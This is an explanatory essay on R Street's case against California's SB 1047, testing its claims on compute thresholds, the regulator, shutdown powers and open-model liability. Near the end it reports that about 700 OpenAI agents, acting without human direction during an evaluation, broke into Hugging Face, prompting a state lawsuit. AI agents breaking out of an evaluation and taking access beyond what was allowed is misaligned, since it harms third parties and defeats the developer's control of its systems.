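# Josh Withrow's opposition to California's SB 1047 frontier AI safety bill

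## The bill and Withrow's case against it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required companies building the largest AI models to plan and test against catastrophic misuse or malfunction. It would have let the state's Attorney General sue those that didn't. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The lobbying was so intense that Newsom said the bill "had created its own weather system", according to *California's AI Act Vetoed* in Communications of the ACM.

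The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposed the bill. Josh Withrow has been a technology policy fellow there since February 2022. According to his staff profile, R Street Institute's *Josh Withrow*, he works on antitrust and other legislation and regulation that affects the tech sector, and aims to promote free markets as the better way to get competition and innovation. He previously spent about a year as director of technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes. Before that, he was a senior policy analyst at FreedomWorks, a small-government advocacy group, from September 2019 to February 2021, according to a careers-site entry, The Org's *Josh Withrow*. His degrees are in classics, history and medieval studies, and he comes to AI as a critic of regulation rather than as an engineer. He still writes about AI for R Street, and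 is one of seven co-authors on its *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026).

### What the bill asked of developers

SB 1047 went through many versions, and the midsummer 2024 text matters most for R Street's objections. The clearest guide to that text is *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June.

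The main duties fell on anyone who trained a "covered model". Until 2027, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations also produced a covered model. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, so no known model qualified in June 2024.

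What developers had to guard against was a "critical harm". The definition had four branches:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- losses on the same scale from a model that acts autonomously in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it with the requisite intent;
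- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against unauthorized access and unsafe modification, and be able to shut down the model and any copies or modified versions it still controlled. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, named the tests that would support that assurance, and described the conditions for a shutdown. It had to send the state a copy, and any later changes, within ten business days. The committee's list of duties did not require the developer to wait for a reply before training.

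Before using or releasing the model, the developer also had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, put reasonable safeguards in place, and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that the model's actions could be traced back to the model. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2028, release would also have required a certificate from a state-accredited outside auditor.

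After release, the bill required the developer to certify its compliance every year and report any safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. An incident was an event that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, such as the theft or escape of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model), a critical failure of the controls around it, or autonomous behavior that no user had requested. Other provisions protected employees who reported violations and required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers renting enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill also planned a public cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups.

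The bill would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to review the annual certifications, accredit the auditors, charge fees to cover its costs and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. The Attorney General would have had the power to sue, but could have asked a court for damages, a shutdown or deletion of the model only after a harm or during an imminent threat to public safety. The committee's summary listed no such condition for fines, which could have reached 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one.

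### Why Wiener and his supporters wanted it

Wiener presented the bill as good for the industry, calling it "a pro safety and pro innovation Bill" at a Senate hearing on 23 April, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). In his statement to the Assembly committee, he said the previous decade had taught hard lessons about letting a new technology grow without anyone evaluating or mitigating its risks. He said the bill would apply those lessons to the most powerful AI systems while leaving room for their benefits in medicine, climate science and wildfire forecasting. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

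The committee's analysis gives the supporters' argument at more length. They argued that AI capabilities are hard to predict and advance faster than legislatures can act, so a state that waits for a disaster before writing rules will write them too late. The analysis quotes the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, making this point. It also cites an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that their employers had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Leading developers had already promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and the supporters wanted to make those promises legally binding.

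The committee also argued that the cost would be small. The bill covered only models that took more than $100 million of computing to train, and the tests it required broadly matched national and international guidelines as well as procedures that "these developers already claim to implement". This is the supporters' best point against the charge that SB 1047 would cripple the industry, since it is hard to see how a company could be ruined by doing what it says it already does. But the argument leaves out the effect of legal penalties. A cautious company will behave differently when breaking a promise can bring a fine of up to a tenth of the model's development cost than when the promise is only on its website.

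Some people who work on AI agreed with Wiener. In a commentary for Fortune, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) called the bill a "light touch and measured first step". More than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed open letters urging Newsom to approve it, according to Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*. The editorial board of the Los Angeles Times (2024) also backed the bill.

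### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The first text already contained two features that critics attacked all summer: the Frontier Model Division, then inside the Department of Technology, and the perjury penalty. An early critique from a technology think tank, ITIF's *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), singled out the penalty. Developers would have had to certify a model's future behavior before training it, and a false certification would have been a crime. The spring versions tied this to a "limited duty exemption", which freed a developer from most of the other duties only if it could certify in advance that the model would have no hazardous capability.

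The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The bill changed faster in the Assembly, where LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The amendments from the June hearing abolished the limited duty exemption, added the audits starting in 2028, and put the Division under a five-member board in the Government Operations Agency. They also gave the Division a new power to change by regulation, from 2027, the amount of computing that made a model "covered".

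Wiener's August amendments responded to industry complaints, as Fortune (2024) reported shortly before the Assembly vote, and changed the parts of the bill that critics disliked most. They removed the Frontier Model Division and gave some of its functions, including the power to revise the definition of a covered model, to the Government Operations Agency. They also removed the criminal penalty for perjury, so a developer who lied about compliance would face only civil penalties. Developers would now have to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, as Kohler (2024) describes in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, an account of the final bill for the Carnegie Endowment.

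The standard for developers also changed, from "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk to "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, and it means taking the precautions that a sensible person would take. In a Lawfare discussion, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier called it the traditional expectation of a liability regime. "Reasonable assurance" had no such history, and a nervous developer could read it as close to a guarantee.

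The last of the August changes limited the Attorney General's power to act before anything had gone wrong. A developer could have faced a fine under the June text for a poor protocol or a missed test even if nobody had been harmed, but the August text allowed the Attorney General to seek a fine for a safety violation only if it had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction before that point.

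R Street did not think these amendments were enough. On 27 August, it joined seven other organizations in a letter to the governor, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). The coalition acknowledged that the amendments were made in good faith but argued that the bill was still fundamentally flawed because "it regulates model development instead of misuse". It also objected that CalCompute, the only part of the bill meant to help researchers, had been reduced to a feasibility study. The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September.

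### The 2024 op-ed

Apart from the coalition letter, R Street's fullest statement against the bill while it was pending is a short op-ed, *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation*. The copy on R Street's website gives no byline, date or original outlet. Withrow's authorship is unconfirmed, so the op-ed's arguments can safely be attributed only to R Street.

The op-ed argues that SB 1047 gets the default wrong. In most of the American economy, a company may sell a new product without prior permission and is held responsible afterwards for the damage it does. The op-ed says the bill would reverse this for AI by requiring "permission from the state at every turn" and treating new models as "dangerous until certified otherwise". Technology would then advance only as fast as officials could supervise it, and the benefits in health care, agriculture and transportation would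 arrive late or reach China first. R Street wants the state to regulate particular uses of AI according to a sober estimate of their risks, and it thinks existing law can deal with most of them. The more specific objections all rest on this idea: that the computing threshold is arbitrary, that the new regulator has too much power, and that developers of open-source models would be responsible for what others do with their models.

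The op-ed was probably written between late June and 19 August 2024, because it describes the bill as it stood then. It says that the Frontier Model Division "would have the power to adjust this threshold", a power the Division gained only with the June amendments. It also objects to the Division itself and to prosecutions for perjury, both of which the August amendments removed. An author with an out-of-date copy of the bill could have written it slightly later, but not much later, because it describes legislators as still close to passing the bill.

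The thesis only loosely fits even that text. "Dangerous until certified otherwise" reasonably describes the spring versions, in which a developer had to certify in advance that a model was harmless to escape the full set of duties. The June amendments had removed that arrangement. Developers would still have had to write plans, run tests and file papers, but they would mostly have judged for themselves whether a model was safe to release, and the committee's analysis stated outright that the bill did not create a licensing regime. The closest thing to permission was the auditor's certificate, which would have come from a private firm and which no developer would have needed until 2028. The op-ed's claim about the state's role did have some basis, though. The Division would have decided which auditors could issue those certificates and, from 2027, how much computing brought a model under the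 law.

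## The compute threshold and the new regulator

Supporters of SB 1047 said it would affect only the developers of the very largest models. In an op-ed, the R Street Institute called the threshold arbitrary and predicted that more and more small companies would exceed it as computing became faster and cheaper.

Computing does keep getting cheaper, but the prediction overlooks the bill's cost requirement. A newly trained model was covered only if its training exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. Cheaper computing makes it easier to reach 10^26 operations, but it also makes those operations less likely to cost more than $100 million.

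### Who would have crossed the threshold

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a developer rents all its chips at one price, and no failed runs add to the cost. Training with 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. The speed and prices are illustrative.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Training size above which the bill applies |
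|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 1.0 × 10^26 operations |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 operations |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 operations |

For newly trained models, R Street had the effect of cheaper computing backwards, because lower prices take models out of the bill's scope. The bill covers a model trained with slightly over 10^26 operations when computing costs $2 an hour, but not at $1 an hour, when the same model costs about $69 million. Below about $1.44 an hour, only the $100 million cost threshold matters. Faster chips have the same effect as lower prices. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) similarly noted of the July version of the bill that $100 million would buy more computing over time.

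More models could still have come under the bill because companies were spending more. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, sent Wiener a letter, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), citing an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. Even if the price of computing halved every year, the costs of a developer that kept up with this growth would double each year. A company that spent $30 million on a model in 2024 would spend more than $100 million on one in 2026.

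A company that can spend $100 million on computing to train one model is hard to call small. Andreessen Horowitz replied that many AI startups, including some it funds, had raised well over $100 million to train their models. This is a fair point about young companies, which may have few lawyers even if they have plenty of chips. But the bill's threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, and a startup can raise $100 million without spending it all on one training run.

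The letter also warned that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations and that the number of covered models would probably at least triple within a year. That threshold was the wrong test for those models, because it applied to the computing used to fine-tune a model that the bill already covered, and no such model was known to exist. The three models also came from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which were not the companies R Street was worried about.

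From 2027, the regulator could have covered more models by lowering the compute threshold, but the $100 million minimum training cost would have limited the effect. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so even adopting the European Union's threshold of 10^25 would have added only models between 7.2 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. At $1 per chip-hour, it would have added no models, because $100 million would buy more than 10^26 operations.

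R Street's objection is much stronger for fine-tuning. Under the June text, fine-tuning a covered model using 3 × 10^25 operations produced a new covered model, whatever the cost. On the same assumptions, that much fine-tuning costs $42 million at $2 per chip-hour and $21 million at $1, and the developer would have remained covered however far the price fell. The op-ed mistakenly described the threshold as a level of computing power and cost used to "adapt and fine-tune" a model, but fine-tuning was the only way to create a covered model without meeting a cost test.

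The regulator could also have lowered the fine-tuning figure, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave it a reason. In its June analysis, the committee noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee put this at roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), compared with a leaked estimate of 13 trillion for GPT-4's original training. A regulator that took this seriously might have set the figure low enough to cover fairly small companies that adapted someone else's model.

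The August amendments mostly fixed the problem. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million, and it gave the regulator no power to change that amount.

### The pacing problem

R Street knew that officials could adjust the compute threshold, but it doubted that they could do so fast enough, because AI would keep changing while they studied the evidence and drafted a new number. It called this the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it.

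As a precedent for this worry, Andreessen Horowitz pointed to American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of supercomputers by speed and would cover today's smartphones. In the firm's interview *SB 1047 what you need to know with anjney midha*, Anjney Midha said that attempts to capture the state of a fast-improving technology become obsolete "incredibly fast".

Supporters of regulation drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024) noted that a U.S. House task force planned to draft AI policy over several years, and argued that the risks needed to be addressed sooner.

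The Assembly committee responded with a threshold that could be raised or lowered. Better training data and designs might make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, which would require a lower threshold. Models trained with 10^26 operations might also prove harmless, and testing them all would waste the regulator's time. The June amendments therefore required the threshold to be revised every year, with the first revision due by 1 January 2027.

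Annual revision is slow compared with the pace of AI development. At the growth rate in Andreessen Horowitz's letter, training compute would increase about 17-fold in the two years before the first deadline for revising the threshold. If the regulator missed that deadline, the original threshold would stay in force.

But a threshold doesn't become wrong just because the industry builds bigger models. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a blog post supporting an earlier version of the bill, points out that if models become dangerous at some size, a threshold that rises automatically with the industry will eventually pass that size and exempt the models that most need testing. The sensible reason to raise the threshold is evidence that larger models are safe. The post conceded that 10^26 operations might be trivial in thirty years, and that the law would then burden academics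 and small startups if nobody updated it. The $100 million minimum later removed most of that risk.

The pacing problem was more serious for the bill's supporters than for small companies. As developers learned to get more from less computing, someone might train a dangerous model for $60 million. The regulator could not have covered that model by lowering the computing threshold, and the committee acknowledged that the Legislature might have to change the dollar threshold. If the Legislature acted slowly, small companies would have stayed exempt, but the safety rules would have had a gap.

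The earlier version of the bill had tried to deal with this by also covering any model that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. That test is less arbitrary because it looks at what a model can do, but it is also vaguer because somebody has to choose the benchmarks. The June text dropped it and kept the 10^26 figure, which matched the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI, as Foley & Lardner noted. R Street was right that nothing special happens at 10^26 operations, but a developer could at least estimate in advance whether a planned model would exceed that number.

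### The regulator's scope, fees and "kill switch"

R Street's most alarming claims were that the Frontier Model Division would have sweeping authority to make rules and to define its own scope by deciding which models were reasonably able to cause a critical harm.

The June text left that judgment to developers. The Division controlled only the computing thresholds. It had to keep them in line with scientific literature, technological developments and accepted standards, and consider similar federal thresholds and the views of industry, academics and open-source developers. An earlier draft had required developers to implement the Division's guidance on safety, but the June amendments required them only to consider it.

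Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that the bill put no guardrails on changes to the threshold. This is wrong, since both the June text and the final bill list them. But the limits are loose, because a regulator told to cover the models that pose "the greatest risk" has wide discretion. The committee was also concerned about this. It said its amendments let the Division determine both who had to comply and how strictly to enforce compliance, and it added the five-member supervising board for that reason. The Division did have some power over its own scope, but R Street exaggerated it.

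The op-ed also said that the Division could fund itself through fees on companies seeking approval, "effectively a tax on new AI models". Companies would have paid fees, including one for submitting a certification, but the certification was a company's own statement that it had complied, not a request for approval. The fees could not exceed the reasonable cost of running the program, and the Division could spend the money only if the Legislature appropriated it, so the Division would not really have funded itself. R Street could have made a better argument about the size of the fees, because so few developers would have shared the cost of an agency.

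The claim about the "kill switch" was false. According to the op-ed, developers would have to build in a switch that the Division could use "in its sole discretion" to shut down a model and any derivatives. Under the June text, the developer kept the shutdown capability, and only a court could order its use, at the Attorney General's request. The Division's closest related power was to issue guidance on which AI incidents might amount to a state of emergency.

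NetChoice, a technology trade association, made the same mistake as R Street when it warned that a model could be shut down "at the whims of a regulator". The actual provision did give startups reason to worry. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that a business built on somebody else's model could suddenly lose access to it after a court order, and that hackers might exploit a shutdown mechanism. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers, including startups, who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

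The claim about derivatives had slightly more basis. The June definition of a "full shutdown" included derivatives only if the developer controlled them, but set no such condition for the covered model itself. Andreessen Horowitz read this as a duty to shut down models that had left the developer's control. That reading is doubtful, because the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Representative Zoe Lofgren that developers had no such duty once a model was out of their possession. The August amendments settled the matter by adding the words "controlled by a developer".

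Those amendments also removed the Division and the fees that R Street had complained about. The Government Operations Agency would instead have revised the compute thresholds, with the approval of a nine-member board, and written binding rules for the annual audits. Opponents of the final bill could still object to how much discretion it gave officials.

### Regulating models or applications

The R Street Institute proposed instead to regulate the uses of AI and rely mostly on existing law. Withrow took a similar position in R Street's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* (2025). He wrote that new technologies should develop freely and that regulation should address "specific, concrete risks" as people discover them.

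Colorado had already passed a law closer to this approach. Foley & Lardner explained that it regulates AI by business sector or application, while SB 1047 was based on the size of the model. Under a rule about uses, the same duties apply to software that screens job applicants whether it cost $10,000 or $1 billion to train. The rule doesn't go out of date when chips improve, and officials can look at actual users and victims. Andreessen Horowitz said that federal law already makes it a crime to create biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

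Wiener and his supporters replied that a model's general capabilities can be dangerous before anyone has built an application. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the successor bill, says that a frontier model "could help cure disease or design the next pandemic". In his letter to Lofgren, Wiener cited the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. Someone who uses a general-purpose model to design a pathogen won't register it as a high-risk application, and someone who steals the model's weights may never deploy a product. Criminal law can punish the misuse afterwards, but it doesn't require the developer to check beforehand whether the model can help with it.

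Supporters could make this argument and still accept rules about applications. Wiener told Lofgren that about 30 AI bills were still moving through the Legislature, and many dealt with particular uses, such as deepfakes in election advertising.

Testing was the weak point in their case. Andreessen Horowitz complained that there were no standardized measures of AI safety, and a developer can't easily prove that it has looked for every dangerous capability. Wiener answered that a federal standards agency had already published draft guidance and that a state that waited for complete standards would never legislate. He was probably right about that, but developers would still have had to comply while the standards were unfinished.

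R Street's approach seems reasonable for most harms. If a bank's software treats borrowers unfairly, the victims can sue and the state can tighten its rules before another bank makes the same mistake. The approach is much less reassuring for the kinds of harm SB 1047 was about, where the first mistake could cause an epidemic or the collapse of a power grid. The op-ed offered no way to find a dangerous capability before somebody used it.

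## Developer liability and open-source models

The R Street Institute thought SB 1047 would do the most damage to open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. (Most are more accurately called "open-weight," since their makers publish the trained weights but often not the data behind them.) It argued that a developer would have to certify that its own model and any "spin-offs created by others" were incapable of serious harm. Because nobody can predict what strangers will build, some developers would guess wrong and could face a perjury trial and a fine of up to 30 percent of the model's development cost. In R Street's view, that risk would cripple the release of open models and leave newcomers paying for closed ones from the largest technology companies.

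### What developers had to certify

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in its text of 3 July 2024, required a senior executive to sign a certificate under penalty of perjury within 30 days of a model's release and again every year. The executive certified that the company had complied with the bill's safety duties, not that the model was "incapable" of harm. The certificate also had to describe the critical harms that the model and its derivatives (copies and modified versions) might reasonably cause, and to assess the risk that the company's safety plan would fail to prevent them.

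The duties were also weaker than R Street suggested. The safety plan had to give only "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk, and the July text stated that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) criticizes opponents who claimed that developers would have to prove or guarantee the safety of every possible use, a mistake R Street also made when it used the word "incapable".

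Another clause gave slightly more support for the word. The July text banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative "can" cause or enable a critical harm, which emphasized what the model could do rather than what was likely to happen. The final bill changed "can" to "will".

The perjury claim is wrong. Brookings explains that California convicts people of perjury only if they willfully state as true something they know is false. Wiener had made the same point to two of the bill's loudest critics, Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator, which had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote, and neither are incorrect predictions about a model's performance.

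Prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges, but some people worried that an ambitious one might threaten a company with them. An executive could reasonably worry about this when the tests are immature and he or she has to sign personally. The problem is much smaller than the one R Street described, and the August amendments removed it by leaving only civil penalties for false statements.

### A harmless model retrained to spread malware

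R Street gave an example: if a "bad actor" trained an "otherwise innocuous" open-source model to spread malware, the state would hold the original developer liable under the bill.

Most open models fell below SB 1047's size thresholds, so a university or startup that released one of them would have had no duties under the bill, whatever criminals did with it. Suppose instead that the model comes from a large company that spent $120 million on computing to train it.

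The malware would then have to cause serious harm. R Street described this as "$500 million or more in damages", but the bill's cyberattack provision also required the target to be critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power grids whose failure would have a debilitating effect on the state. Under the July text, the provision covered only attacks for which the model gave precise instructions. The final bill added attacks that the model carried out itself. Malware that steals credit card numbers would not normally qualify. A model that spread malware with little human supervision might qualify under a separate provision on autonomous conduct, which was not limited to infrastructure but still required at least $500 million in damage.

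Liability also depended on how innocuous the original model was. The July definition covered harm that a derivative "caused or enabled", which is broad enough to include a case where the criminal supplied nearly all the expertise. The final bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required the model or derivative to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. The developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model also had to have caused or materially enabled it. If the criminal could have used any other model just as well, the developer would have had a good defense.

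R Street was right that the original developer would have been responsible for the retrained copy. Under the July text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with less than 3 × 10^25 operations created only a derivative, and the original developer had to maintain reasonable safeguards against critical harm from derivatives, including those it no longer controlled. Retraining a model to write malware would take a tiny fraction of that amount, so the original developer would have kept its duties. This was still an improvement on the 16 May version, which, as Brookings notes, let other people alter a model indefinitely without taking over the liability.

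The final bill's $10 million minimum for becoming a new developer appears to contain a drafting error. In AGORA's copy, the minimum also applies to derivatives, so read literally, a copy fine-tuned for less, such as the criminal's version, would not count as a derivative at all. The legislators almost certainly did not intend this, and a developer would have been unwise to rely on it. Courts would have had to interpret the bill liberally in line with its purposes, and a harm could still count if the original model had materially enabled it.

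A catastrophe caused by a derivative model would not by itself have made the original developer liable. The Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties, for example by skipping tests for dangerous capabilities. Under the final bill, liability would have depended mainly on whether the developer took reasonable care. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

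If the developer had failed in its duties, it could have been fined up to 10 percent for a first violation and up to 30 percent only for a later one. R Street also used the wrong base for the calculation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the base in June as the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and by July it was the cost of computing alone. For the $120 million model, the limits would have been $12 million and $36 million. A $12 million fine would hardly cripple a company that can spend $120 million on one training run.

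The final bill allowed these fines only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the condition as critical harm, which understates developers' liability. The $500 million figure defined what a developer had to guard against, but a violation that caused any death, injury, property damage or theft could lead to a fine. Malware that did $5 million of damage could therefore have led to one, if the developer's neglect of its duties had caused the damage.

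R Street overlooked the larger financial risk. Both versions of the bill let the Attorney General seek monetary and punitive damages, with no cap tied to the cost of training. After a $500 million attack, those damages could be far larger than a $12 million fine. Both versions also voided contract terms waiving this liability or shifting it to users. This would have mattered a lot for open models, because open-source licenses usually disclaim the developer's liability for what users do.

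### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Open models would remain a problem for the bill's defenders even if they corrected nearly all of R Street's wording. Brookings concedes that SB 1047 would make open release harder if a jury found that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities was a failure of reasonable care. It says a jury could find this because a committed person can strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

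A company that keeps its model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers, close their accounts, and fix weaknesses. Most of these precautions stop working once people have the weights on their own computers, and the company can't recall the copies. The developer of an open model can remove dangerous material from the training data or release the model in stages. But if the model is still dangerous without its safeguards, the only reliable precaution left is not to release it.

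R Street's claim that developers can't predict what others will build only partly answers this. A developer had to consider only a short list of extreme harms, and it could test for them by acting as an attacker would, for example by retraining the model to attack a power grid and seeing how much it helped. The bill encouraged such tests by requiring the safety plan to describe how testing assessed later modifications. The tests would catch some dangerous models, but they would not show what an attacker could do two years later with better data and methods, when the weights would already be widely available.

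Liability also gives developers an economic reason to release too few open models. Suppose an open model would bring its users $50 million of benefits, with a 1 percent chance of contributing to a $500 million disaster. The expected harm is $5 million, so the release is well worth it for society. But the developer gives the model away and might earn only $2 million from it indirectly. If it expects to pay for any disaster, releasing the model loses it $3 million on average, so it will keep the model closed.

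A court that applied reasonable care well would avoid this result. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Here, withholding the model would cost $50 million to prevent $5 million of expected harm, so releasing it was reasonable and the developer would owe nothing. But the developer can't count on a jury to do this calculation calmly after a $500 million disaster. This is a better argument than R Street's, and it applies to the final bill as well as the July text.

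Supporters could reply that some models should stay closed, and that a law that discouraged the release of a model able to help bring down a power grid would be working as intended. This seems right for models that clearly have such abilities. The problem would be models whose abilities are uncertain, because a cautious legal department would usually advise against releasing them.

### Would closed models have become monopolies?

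R Street predicted that the legal risk would push "emerging developers" toward closed models such as Gemini and GPT-4, creating "AI monopolies". Most of those companies would not have faced that risk. A startup that adapted an open model below the fine-tuning threshold was not a developer under the bill, so it had no liability there to avoid by switching to a closed model. The bill would have hurt it only if the large companies that train open models had stopped releasing them. Even then, it could have used open models that cost less than $100 million to train.

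Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Meta's opposition fits R Street's account, because Meta released open models itself. Rob Sherman, one of its privacy executives, told lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. It is harder to explain why Google and OpenAI, which sold closed models, would fight a law that was supposed to drive customers to them.

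Their opposition doesn't settle the question, though. A company can oppose a rule because of the burden of complying, even if the rule would hurt its competitors more. Google and OpenAI knew they would have to write the plans, pay the auditors and answer to the Attorney General, while any gain from weaker open-source competition was speculative.

The July text also required developers selling access to a covered model to publish uniform prices and barred "noncompetitive activity" in setting prices or access. R Street did not mention this protection, which would have made it harder for a dominant company to favor some customers over others, though published prices would not have replaced a free model. The text also created an advisory committee on open-source AI to advise the Legislature on incentives, including tax credits, for developers of smaller open models. The final bill dropped both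 provisions, so R Street's concern about market power applied slightly more strongly to the bill that passed than to the version it criticized.

Because SB 1047 was vetoed, nobody found out whether it would have reduced open releases. The later success or failure of open models can't settle the question, since their developers never had to comply with the bill.

### How much existing law can do

R Street proposed enforcing existing laws instead, which it said could address "most individualized risks of AI". Limiting the claim to "individualized" risks makes it easier to defend, but also makes it a weak reply to a bill about mass casualties and attacks on infrastructure.

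Existing law applies to AI developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee cites section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. Brookings argues that SB 1047 mostly clarified what this duty means for developers of the largest models, and that the bill's effect on open releases matters only if ordinary tort law (the law of civil wrongs) would not have had the same effect.

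R Street's position is awkward whether or not existing law can hold a developer responsible for carelessly releasing a dangerous model. If it can, open developers already face much of the legal risk that R Street feared. Otherwise, existing law leaves a gap in the very cases that worried Wiener. R Street could answer that the law should punish the criminal who misuses a model rather than its developer. That position is consistent, but the victims of a $500 million attack are unlikely to recover much from a hacker.

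The legal scholar Gabriel Weil also wants to rely on liability, but he favors strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Negligence law requires a victim to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and Weil worries that with advanced AI nobody may know what would have worked. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to look for safer methods that no court would have thought to require. For open models, however, it would make the economic problem certain, because the developer in the example above would bear the whole $5 million of expected harm, however worthwhile the release was. R Street's story of an innocent developer paying for a criminal's changes fits strict liability much better than it fits SB 1047.

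California has since begun to test how far older law reaches. Lecher (2026) reports in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents, acting without human direction during a security evaluation, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice, announcing the suit in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards.

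The legal grounds that reporters describe are much older than SB 53, the narrower AI law that California passed in 2025. Lecher names the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, adds a claim of public nuisance. Neither reporter mentions SB 53, but it could still support the case, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. Bonta wants civil penalties, changes to OpenAI's practices and any profits from the conduct he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

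Florida had already used a similar approach in a June lawsuit over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims under the state's trade practices act alongside negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

These cases support R Street's view that states can take AI companies to court without an AI statute, but they are weaker evidence that existing law is enough. Bonta sued four months after the break-in, and he will have to persuade a court that general words such as "unfair" and "nuisance" required particular safeguards around an experiment. Under SB 1047, he could have compared OpenAI's conduct with a written safety plan that the company had a legal duty to follow.

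But SB 1047 might not have prevented the break-in. The final bill required a developer to assess a model for dangerous capabilities before using it for anything beyond training or "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation. If the models were large enough, OpenAI would still have had to meet the duties that began before training, which were to have a safety plan, be able to shut the models down and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Those duties might have led OpenAI to build a better testing environment, depending on how seriously the company and its auditors took them.

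## Other opponents, the veto and what Withrow said afterwards

Trade associations, AI companies, investors and other think tanks campaigned against SB 1047 in 2024, and many of them made the same points as the R Street Institute.

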